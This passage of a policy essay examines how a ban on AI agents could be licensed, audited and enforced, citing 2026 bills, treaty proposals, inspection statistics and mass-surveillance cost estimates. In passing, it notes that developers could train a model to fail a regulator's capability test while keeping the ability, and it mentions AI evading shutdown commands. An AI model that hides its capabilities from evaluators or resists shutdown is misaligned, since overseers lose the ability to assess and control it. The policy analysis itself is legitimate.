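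Britain's Manchester Compact is still a proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain would seek it during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the governments that matter most. Independent checks could grow into inspections, but the announced aims don't include a ban on any type of AI or a register of chips.

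The leading laboratories have begun to discuss what a limit should measure. Also on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to cooperate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and that developers could easily manipulate it.

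His objection would matter even more under a treaty, where developers might try to cheat. Outsiders can estimate training compute from chips and electricity, but they can't measure perplexity without access to the model. The proposed limits also apply only to frontier models, so a laboratory could respect all of them and still sell general agents, and an individual with a two-year-old open-weight model would stay well below them.

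## Thousands of firms: licensing and delegated monitoring

Inspecting every builder in depth is practical for five laboratories but not for 5,000 firms. Suppose a thorough audit takes one specialist a year, most of it spent reading training data and testing models. Then 5,000 firms would need 5,000 auditors, about as many people as Scher and colleagues think the leading AI companies employ as researchers. The auditors would need much the same skills as those researchers.

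A licensing system needs far fewer people. The government forbids an activity to everyone except applicants who meet certain conditions. Under a ban on agents, licenses would cover the lawful activities closest to building one, such as training large models or renting out the chips and models that somebody could use to make an agent.

Licensing saves work because acting without a license becomes an offense in itself. Prosecutors only have to show that a firm trained a large model without a license, not that the model was an agent or that it hurt anyone. In the United States, anyone who sells guns as a business without a license can go to prison for up to five years, even if every buyer was law-abiding. Licensing also shifts the burden of proof. Normally a government has to prove that a firm is doing something dangerous, but a license applicant has to prove that its plans are safe and pay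 for the tests.

### From application to revocation

The bill in Congress closest to such a system is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It targets superintelligence rather than agents, but a licensing law for either would work in much the same way.

The bill would first pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written its rules. After that, any company that builds or sells such systems would need a charter from the department (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). A firm would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,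 Sanders*, 2026). The early review matters because someone can steal or leak a trained model before the department approves it.

Supervision continues after a firm receives its charter. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that developers would have to give the head of the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says that the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command. A regulator would also need a rule for changes made after approval, because a firm may retrain a model every few weeks, and connecting it to new tools can turn a service into an agent without any retraining.

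The last stage is revocation. Regulators can usually withdraw a license with less evidence than a criminal conviction requires, and the threat is serious for any firm that cannot operate without one. The Sanders–Casar bill adds prison sentences of up to 20 years, ten-year bans on working in the industry, and the dissolution of companies. But revoking an AI developer's license does not delete its model. Officials can count the stock of a gun dealer who loses a license, but they may not know about every disk that holds a copy of a developer's weights.

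License fees can pay for inspections if legislators set them high enough. Fees from American nuclear plants and other licensees cover nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. An American gun dealer pays $200 for the first three years and $90 for each three-year renewal, which covers very little of the cost of inspecting dealers.

### Defining a forbidden agent in law

A licensing law has to say what licensees may not build. If the definition is based on results, inspectors can apply it only after a system has been built, which is too late. The Sanders–Casar bill gives two definitions of superintelligence. One is a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which an inspector can't safely test for. The other is a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Inspectors could test for this in principle, but the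 result would depend on which tasks they chose and which people they compared the system with.

A definition based on how a system works tends to cover too much. "Software that pursues a goal over many steps without human approval" includes a robot vacuum cleaner. Adding the word "general" excludes the vacuum cleaner, but a firm could then sell ten narrow agents that pass work to one another. If the law required a person to approve each plan, the firm could pay someone to approve them all without reviewing them. The lack of a bright line between services and agents, which Drexler noted, is therefore a practical problem for prosecutors.

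Drafters therefore focus on precursors, the measurable things a builder needs before reaching the dangerous result. The IAEA does the same for nuclear weapons. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors track material in those quantities.

The usual precursor for AI is training compute, which is easy to measure, but a fixed threshold misses more agents as methods improve. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall below the Sanders–Casar threshold in a little over two years, though the bill would let officials adjust it. Like the draft treaty's limits, the threshold also doesn't distinguish agents from services.

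Legislators can also list dangerous abilities. The Sanders–Casar bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It gives six examples, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this describes systems already in use. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but its best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI.

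According to Reason, the bill forbids people to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the listed characteristics, and its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The ban on possession would extend a bill written for a few laboratories to individuals. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that wrote working attacks on Firefox, would probably meet the description, so anyone who had downloaded it could be breaking the law from the day it took effect.

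Lists also make evasion easier. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 covered semiautomatic rifles that took detachable magazines and had at least two features from a list, such as a bayonet mount or a folding stock. Manufacturers removed the features and sold nearly the same rifles. An AI company could train a model to fail the regulator's test for a forbidden ability while keeping most of the ability's usefulness. Legislators can avoid this by writing a broad standard and letting officials judge each case, but then honest firms can't be sure what is legal.

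### Licensing the auditors instead of the developers

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 with support from both parties, takes a lighter approach. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold officials could adjust, and its requirements increase with the size of the developer. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists the main ones. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report safety incidents. The very largest would also have to hire independent auditors licensed by the Commerce Department.

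Licensing auditors could help with the shortage of inspectors, because a government that can't examine 5,000 developers may be able to examine 50 auditing firms. But the bill's sponsors don't intend it to cover thousands of developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said it focuses on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

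Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on October 16. The draft also requires outside evaluators, who would have to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The Commerce Department would have to prove this risk to a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

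This is the reverse of a license, because the government has the burden of proof and the developer may proceed until it loses in court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

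Critics also objected that the evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This seems likely, since a developer choosing between two auditors has little commercial reason to pick the stricter one. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would have private clients too, but they could lose their licenses for careless work. The Anthropic draft would also override some state laws on frontier AI and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

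Hashim nonetheless thinks some of the draft's provisions improve on the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democrats have since won a majority, and Casar now also wants a narrower bill against AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Some people who favor regulation still think the original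 bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes a permanent ban by one country alone, although he is open to a temporary pause and recommended an AI agency to the Senate in 2023.

### A firm's choice between complying, cheating and staying out

Whatever the law says, a firm will compare what it can earn by obeying, by secretly breaking the rules, and by leaving the business. Let *B* be the yearly profit that a license makes possible and *C* the cost of complying. Let *G* be the extra profit from secretly building agents, after the expense of hiding them. The regulator imposes a penalty *F* on a cheating firm with probability *d* each year, and wrongly imposes it on an honest firm with probability *e*. The expected yearly results are:

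- complying: B − C − eF
- cheating: B − C + G − dF
- staying out: 0

Complying is better than cheating if

(d − e)F > G

and better than staying out if

eF < B − C

Suppose cheating is worth $10 million a year. With inspectors permanently on site, as a treaty might provide for a few laboratories, the chance of detecting a violation, *d*, might be 80 percent. If the regulator never punishes an honest firm, any penalty above $12.5 million is enough to deter cheating. Among thousands of firms, the regulator might visit one in ten each year and find half of the violations at the firms it visits. That makes *d* 5 percent, and the penalty has to exceed $200 million. Many small firms are not worth that much, and a bankrupt company can't pay more than it has. Legislators therefore add prison sentences and professional bans, which also deter people who have little money.

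Mistakes by regulators complicate this. Suppose a license is worth $3 million a year to an honest firm after compliance costs, and *d* is still 5 percent.

| Yearly chance of punishing an honest firm | Penalty needed to deter cheating | Highest penalty at which honest firms stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $204 million | $3 billion |
| 1% | $250 million | $300 million |
| 2% | $333 million | $150 million |

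In the last row no penalty works, because any fine large enough to stop cheats also drives out honest firms. More inspections don't solve this if they produce mistakes at the same rate. Doubling them halves both figures in the row, to about $167 million and $75 million. A clearer definition of an agent helps, because it lowers *e* without protecting cheats. The difficulty of defining one therefore makes the ban harder to enforce as well as to draft.

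A government can also raise *d* by paying informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial fraud between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. Under a similar program, an engineer who knew about a secret AI agent could become rich by reporting it.

The calculation leaves out firms that build agents without applying for a license. They avoid the cost of compliance, and an inspector who chooses names from the register will never visit them. Regulators have to find them through the companies that sell or rent them chips and models.

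### How often inspectors come

Existing licensing and registration systems show how many inspections governments are willing to fund. The firearms figures come from the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) and cover fiscal 2023. The chemicals figures come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects industrial sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and cover a typical year before the pandemic. The AI figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China and are for the end of 2024. I rounded the numbers of licensees and inspectors.

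| System | Licensees or sites | Inspectors | Inspections a year | Average time between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firearms licenses | 130,000 | 800 | 8,689 | 15 years |
| Chemical sites open to OPCW inspection | 5,000 | Somewhat over 100 | 241 | 20 years |
| Chinese generative AI services | 302 | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

Inspection rates vary widely around these averages. OPCW inspectors visit the few sites allowed to hold the most dangerous chemicals every two or three years, and most ordinary chemical plants far less often. ATF can't inspect a dealer's records more than once a year without a warrant or a specific reason, and most dealers go many years without a visit. It revoked fewer than 200 licenses in 2023. Inspections also depend on political support. The Justice Department's 2026 budget request proposed eliminating 541 of ATF's investigators.

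China relies more on checks before release. A company has to complete a security assessment and then register any generative AI service that it offers to the public and that could influence public opinion. Under the technical standard for this assessment, published in 2024, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and shows that at least 90 percent of a sample of answers are acceptable. It can do the testing itself or hire someone else. Of the 302 services registered by the end of 2024, 238 were added that year, so the system can grow quickly. But its main purpose is to control the content that AI services produce, including on politics, and it exempts models that companies don't offer to the public, so a firm running an agent for its own use would not have to register it.

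Inspections at these rates catch few violations before they do harm, so a licensing system has to work mainly by deterrence. Suppose there are 5,000 firms, inspections stop 5 percent of violations in time, and the limit is still one catastrophe per century. If every violation that gets through is catastrophic, the share of firms attempting one each year can be no more than about two in a million. If only one in 10,000 is catastrophic, the share can be about 2 percent. Licensing is therefore adequate only while illicit agents rarely cause disasters.

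### Making firms watch their customers

Governments can use a licensing system to reach unlicensed builders by requiring licensed companies to monitor their customers. Banks already do this under laws against money laundering. An American bank must verify its customers' identities, learn enough about them to recognize unusual activity, and report cash transactions above $10,000. If it suspects a crime, it generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and it may not tell the customer.

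Cloud companies could do the same for computing. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that they verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much data passes between them. Heavy traffic among thousands of chips suggests a large training run. A company that hosts a model can learn more, because it receives the instructions and returns the answers. It could notice an account that runs through the night, sends the result of each action back to the model, and never pauses for human input.

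China has required something similar since 2023. A company that finds someone using its generative AI service for illegal activity must restrict or cut off the user, keep records, and report the matter to the authorities.

The banking system produces millions of reports a year. In fiscal 2023, FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and almost 21 million reports of large cash transactions. Most suspicious activity reports seem to prompt no further investigation. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, published a survey of 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts from their monitoring software and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. A median of 4 percent of the reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. If that rate held across all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. Europol, the European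 Union's police agency, found in 2017 that authorities investigated about 10 percent of reports of suspicious activity further.

The banks wanted lighter rules, so they had a reason to publish a low number, and investigators can use a report years later without telling the bank. The criminal investigation branch of the US tax service has said that over 80 percent of the cases it recommends for prosecution involve a main suspect who appears in a bank report. This shows that the reports help investigators who already have a suspect in mind, but not that they reveal unknown criminals. To enforce a ban on agents, reports would have to reveal unknown offenders before the agent caused any harm.

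Banks file so many reports partly because the law punishes them for missing a criminal but protects them when they report an innocent customer. AI companies would face the same incentives, so they would probably report many security researchers and biologists, whose ordinary work looks suspicious, and close some of their accounts.

Some firms will also neglect the monitoring. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the Justice Department, its automated system had failed to monitor 92 percent of its transactions by volume, worth about $18 trillion, over more than six years. Regulators were inspecting the bank throughout that period. An AI provider that saved money by neglecting monitoring might be just as hard to catch.

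Reporting thresholds create another gap. Bank customers sometimes split a large deposit into several small ones to stay below $10,000, and Congress had to make the splitting itself a crime. Someone training an agent could likewise stay below a threshold by renting chips from several companies. A small builder would be below it without splitting anything. The $77,000 agent from the earlier example uses eleven H100s for three months, or less than 10²³ operations, which is under a hundredth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. To catch a customer that small, cloud companies would have to report ordinary small businesses, and they still would not see models that people run on their own machines.

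### Individuals under a system for firms

Delegated monitoring makes licensed firms watch their customers, so governments start monitoring individuals under licensing, not after it has failed, as the argument assumes. The state can watch hundreds of millions of people through a few thousand companies, and most of those people will never know whether someone has reported them.

They also have little legal protection. In 1976, the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Miller* that bank customers have no constitutional right to privacy in the records their bank keeps about them. Conversations with an AI service can reveal far more than payments do, including people's illnesses, political opinions and marital problems. A rule that only required cloud companies to report the number of chips each customer rents would be much less intrusive, but it would miss nearly all the agents that people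 build by connecting an existing model to tools.

US gun law is a compromise that lets the government trace a gun without having a list of everyone who owns one. Licensed dealers check each buyer's background and keep a record of the sale, but a 1986 law forbids the federal government from turning these records into a national registry of gun owners. When police find a gun at a crime scene, they ask ATF to trace it, and ATF contacts the manufacturer and then the dealer. The separation between the government and the records is imperfect, because dealers who close must send theirs to ATF, which now holds hundreds of millions of them. The system is also better suited to investigating crimes than to preventing them, and a ban on agents might need prevention.

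### Whether licensing entrenches large companies

Critics of AI licensing often say that it protects the biggest companies from competition. It can do this because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If an application, an audit and a legal team cost $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.02 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with $5 million spends 40 percent. Europe's data protection law had a similar effect. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that, soon after the law came into force in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and the supplier market became about 17 percent more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

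Large companies also help to write the rules. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, and Anthropic's draft followed in the autumn. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision. The complaint about Anthropic's draft was that it would regulate too little. A company trying to keep out rivals would want expensive audits and a strict license. Because Anthropic's draft has cheap audits and no license, it looks more like an attempt to limit the government's power over Anthropic than to block startups.

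Licensing would probably make little difference to competition at the frontier, because a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing can easily afford the paperwork. The cost would fall mainly on smaller firms that adapt open-weight models or sell specialized services. A regulator could reduce that cost by charging fees in proportion to revenue and testing small firms' models for free.

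The simplest way to protect small firms is to exempt them, as the FRONTIER Act largely does. This suits a law about the most advanced models better than a ban on agents. Most of the new builders who enter each year as costs fall are small, so exempting them would eventually leave most builders outside the system.

Concentration also makes enforcement easier, which gives regulators a reason to tolerate it. Ten large companies are easier to inspect than 5,000 small ones, and if they host most of the models, they can monitor most of the users. But a government that relies on these companies for monitoring will find it hard to revoke a license, since it could lose much of that monitoring.

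## Millions of individuals: what monitoring would involve

Cloud companies can report what their customers do, but they cannot see a model that runs on its owner's computer. A hobbyist could download an open-weight model small enough for a gaming PC, ask a coding service for a short program that gives the model a goal and some tools, and leave it running. For now the agent would be much weaker than the best ones, but the hobbyist could download a better model every few months.

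An individual who builds an agent has no license for the authorities to revoke and no data center for them to inspect, so the authorities have to find the agent some other way, and before it does harm.

### Where a home-built agent could be noticed

| Point of detection | What the authorities must collect | About whom | How an ordinary builder escapes notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware sales | Buyers' names and purchases | Everyone who buys a powerful computer | Uses a computer bought earlier |
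| The device itself | Programs, files and screen contents | Every computer owner | Uses an old machine without the monitoring software |
| Network traffic | Sites visited and amounts of data | Every internet subscriber | Produces traffic that looks like ordinary browsing |
| Code and model repositories | Records of downloads and uploads | Millions of programmers and students | Gets a copy from a friend |
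| Electricity use | Detailed meter readings | Every household | Uses no more power than a video game does |
| Informants | Tips from family, friends and colleagues | Anyone whom somebody suspects | Works alone and tells nobody |
| The agent's actions | Logins, messages and payments | Every user of online services | Runs an agent that passes for a person or a lawful service |

Records of hardware sales and electricity use help inspectors find large clusters, but they are almost useless for finding individuals. Shops sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly to people who play games. A card working at full speed draws a few hundred watts, less than a hair dryer.

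Repositories look more promising, because a few websites host most of the public models and code. A regulator could make those sites check identities and log downloads. But the log would include millions of people with lawful reasons to download, and it would not record copies that someone shared after downloading a model. A 20-gigabyte model file is smaller than many video games and fits on a cheap memory stick.

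Informants expose projects that have staff, but a hobbyist has none. Informants would still catch people who boast, ask for help online or sell what their agent produces. Most of these people have ordinary motives, while someone planning an attack has more reason to keep quiet.

Watching the agent's actions is the least intrusive approach, since banks and websites already look for automated activity on their own systems. However, lawful AI services also log in, send messages and make payments for their users, so a website would need a way to distinguish them from banned agents. This approach also detects an agent only after it has started acting, which is too late if its first visible act is the harmful one.

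The model, the program and the goal are all visible only on the device itself. Finding a model there would not prove that someone is running an agent, because a ban on agents lets people run AI services at home. An agent may differ from a permitted service by only a few hundred lines of code and one sentence of instructions, so monitoring software would have to read what people write. A government could make monitoring easier by forbidding open-weight models on home computers. The software could then look only for model files, but this broader ban would take away many of the services that supporters of the ban on agents want people to have.

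The authorities could also combine weak signals. Someone who bought a large graphics card, downloaded a model and leaves the computer on all night is more suspicious than someone who did only one of these things. But many computer science students do all three, and the authorities would have to merge sales, internet and electricity records for the whole population to find everyone who does.

### Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon

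Bostrom imagines a government that watches everybody instead of looking for separate clues. In his High-tech Panopticon, each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements, the objects nearby and the situation.

If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers may take off the tag only where there are enough other sensors, which includes most buildings and cars. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other people and AI systems watch the officers to prevent abuse.

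Encryption would not protect a builder from this system, because the cameras would record what people type and what appears on their screens. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could already prevent a considerable share of the disasters that would follow if destruction became easy.

His examples are mostly physical, though, and the tag suits them better than it suits software. The tag would record a person handling the parts of a bomb, but an AI agent can keep running while the person who started it does something else. The system would have to recognize the few minutes in which the builder set up the agent, perhaps by dictating a single request to a coding service. To enforce a ban on agents, a government would probably need monitoring software on every computer as well as the tags.

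Work on a monitoring system would also have to start early, because Bostrom expects it to take many years to build, while a newly published discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. A government that wanted to be ready would therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, which carries its own political risk.

### Whether $140 a year is enough

Bostrom writes that continuously monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. He uses $140 as a threshold and does not estimate what the system would actually cost. The table checks the arithmetic for 2019, when he published the figure, and for 2026, using rounded figures for population and GDP.

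| Year | World population | Yearly cost at $140 each | Share of GDP at market exchange rates | Share of GDP at purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.8 billion | $1.09 trillion | 1.2% of $88 trillion | 0.8% of $135 trillion |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | $1.16 trillion | Just under 1% of $120 trillion | 0.5% of $215 trillion |

At market exchange rates, the claim was slightly wrong in 2019 and is about right today. At purchasing power, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, it was right in 2019 and still is. Market rates are the better measure for imported cameras and chips, and purchasing power for local wages. Either way, the sum is less than half of world military spending.

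A more serious doubt is whether $140 per person per year is enough. Keeping one officer on duty day and night takes about five employees. At $28,000 each, they would use up the entire $140,000 budget for a thousand people, leaving nothing for the tags. If a quarter of the money went to officers, there would be one on duty for every 4,000 people. An officer who spent ten minutes on each alarm could handle 144 a day, so the AI could flag each person about once a month at most.

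The average cost of $140 per person would also be harder for poor countries to pay. In a country with an income of $1,000 per person, it would take 14 percent of that income. Rich countries would have to pay for monitoring in poor countries or accept that it would not happen there.

Bostrom adds that the system would plausibly save money overall at this price, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. These savings depend on the system working as well as he supposes.

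### Cheaper tracking and cheaper reading

The best measurements of falling surveillance costs concern location. In *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case, police had tracked a suspect's car with a GPS device for 28 days. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, by Bankston and Soltani, compares the hourly cost of the methods police use to track location. Following one person secretly costs $250 an hour on foot and $275 by car, according to The Dish's *Digital Stakeouts Are Dirt Cheap* (2014). A GPS device can cost pennies an hour when the cost of installing it is spread over several days of tracking, and location data from a phone company can be cheaper still, as Reason's *The Surveillance State, Now at Bargain-Basement Prices* reports.

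At these rates, following the suspect by car around the clock for 28 days would have cost about $185,000. A GPS device, even at 50 cents an hour, would have cost $336. The two researchers proposed a legal test based on such comparisons. As Soltani (2014) summarizes it in *The Cost of Surveillance*, a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it is ten times cheaper than the old one. The reasoning is that the expense of following people used to protect most of them from it, whatever the law allowed.

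These figures are more than a decade old, and they cover only a person's location, which reveals little about what is on their computer. They are also still high compared with the Panopticon's $140 a year, or 1.6 cents an hour. The National Interest's *The Shrinking Price of Mass Surveillance* mentions an estimate that the US National Security Agency's surveillance cost $574 per taxpayer a year, or 6.5 cents an hour. But that estimate is the agency's spending divided among the people who pay for it, and adding one more person to an existing system costs much less.

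Collecting data became cheap while people still had to be paid to read the messages and watch the recordings. AI now makes that work cheap too. Suppose 50,000 words pass across a person's screen each day. A human would need more than three hours a day to read them, which would cost about $24,000 a year at $20 an hour. An AI model priced at 10 cents per million tokens (the pieces of words it processes) could read them for about $2.50 a year.

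Video costs more. If the model needs 250 tokens for each image and looks at one image a second, monitoring one person costs about $790 a year at the same price per token. One image every ten seconds would cost $79, but the model might miss a short action. If prices keep falling at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, in about a year it will cost less than $140 a year to check an image every second. These prices are only illustrative and leave out tags, data transmission and staff, but the cost of having a model read the data will probably not protect people's privacy for long.

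AI can also interpret what people write, where older software searched for keywords. It could connect a question someone asked in March with a download in June, or recognize a plan from several messages that don't look suspicious individually. This could also reduce mistakes, for instance by noticing that a man who writes about attacking a hospital's network works for the hospital.

### The false-alarm problem

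Suppose 5 million people can build an agent at home and 5 of them are planning a catastrophe. A detector that checks everyone once and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of innocent people would produce about 5,000 false alarms and at most 5 true ones. A person it flags would therefore have at most about a one in a thousand chance of being dangerous.

More generally, let *b* be the share of violators in the population, *s* the share of violators whom the detector flags, and *f* the share of innocent people whom it flags. The probability that a flagged person is a violator is

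P = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

When violators are this rare, the result depends almost entirely on *f*. The table assumes that the detector never misses anyone.

| Innocent people flagged | False alarms among 5 million | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 500 | 1% |
| One in a million | 5 | 50% |

Bostrom imagines governments locking people up in advance when unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 percent chance that they will try to destroy a city. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The detector with a 0.1 percent error rate would flag about a thousand innocent people for every real plotter, ten times more than even that standard allows.

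The calculation also understates the number of false alarms. The government doesn't know in advance which 5 million people are able to build an agent, so it has to check everybody else too. At the same error rate, checking the world's population once yields 8.3 million false alarms. A continuous system would also check people repeatedly. If it made new mistakes at this rate every day, the 5 million alone would produce 5,000 false alarms a day. If examining one computer took an investigator a working day, keeping up would require 5,000 investigators.

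A second test could greatly reduce the 5,000 false alarms. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of innocent people, and its errors were independent of the first test's, only about 5 would remain. In practice the errors would overlap, because if one program flags a security researcher as an attacker, the next probably will too. Officials might put such people on a list of known false alarms, but dangerous builders would then have a strong incentive to get on the list.

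Extra tests also let more violators through if a person has to be flagged by every test. If each of two tests independently catches 90 percent of violators, both will flag only 81 percent of them, while the example with five undeterrable builders required catching 99.8 percent. To miss almost nobody, the authorities have to set each test to flag people on slight evidence, which raises the number of false alarms again.

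False alarms are less of a problem if the aim is to catch every illicit agent, not just the dangerous ones. If 1 percent of the 5 million people break the ban, a detector that catches every violator and has the same error rate finds 50,000 violators and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so more than nine alarms in ten are genuine. Monitoring could therefore enforce the ban quite accurately against shopkeepers and hobbyists, but it would not single out the dangerous builders.

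### American restrictions on encryption

Governments have tried before to control what people do with software and machines in their own homes. In the 1990s, the United States restricted encryption because officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it to hide their messages. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe how the government limited exports, proposed backdoors for reading private communications, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software.

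The programmer was Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Protesters meanwhile wore T-shirts printed with code for the RSA method to show how hard it is to treat a few lines of text as a weapon. Court rulings and executive branch decisions had removed most of the restrictions by 2000, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

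The rules did lasting damage. To comply with them, American companies had sold products with weakened encryption abroad. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak keys, which let attackers break into supposedly secure connections. US officials have since reversed their advice. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies, they recommended encrypted messaging to the public.

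Encryption is an encouraging precedent for anyone hoping to get around a ban on agents, since a model's weights are also data that people can copy. But the United States never forbade its residents to use encryption at home, so it never tried the kind of enforcement a ban on agents would need. Companies also wanted encryption badly, and nobody could point to a catastrophe it had caused. A deadly attack by an illicit agent might change how courts and voters see the matter.

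Attempts to restrict instructions have run into similar limits. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. A similar rule for agents would leave ordinary programming tutorials legal, which are enough to build a simple agent.

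Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that a government determined to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to demand more and more control over models and research. They ask supporters of such policies to say in advance where they would stop.

### Europe's plan to scan private messages

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that critics call Chat Control. It included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages. Only the sender and the recipient can read these, so software would have to check them on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, cites a 2021 paper in which cryptographers and security researchers argued that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

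The plan has narrowed considerably since then. In November 2025, the member states dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages from their version, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). By June 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages. In July, the EU adopted a temporary rule that lets companies scan messages voluntarily until April 2028 but exempts encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

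The remaining dispute is about whom companies may scan and what they may look for. According to a German diplomatic cable of November 18, at least nine countries want companies to be free to search for known abuse images, new ones, and adults trying to groom children. The European Parliament wants searches only for known images, and only among specific users. It also insists that a judge approve the searches first, as Rudl (2026) explains in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

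Nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* by Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the proposal. Important points were still open on December 2, Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, and the next round of talks is due on December 8.

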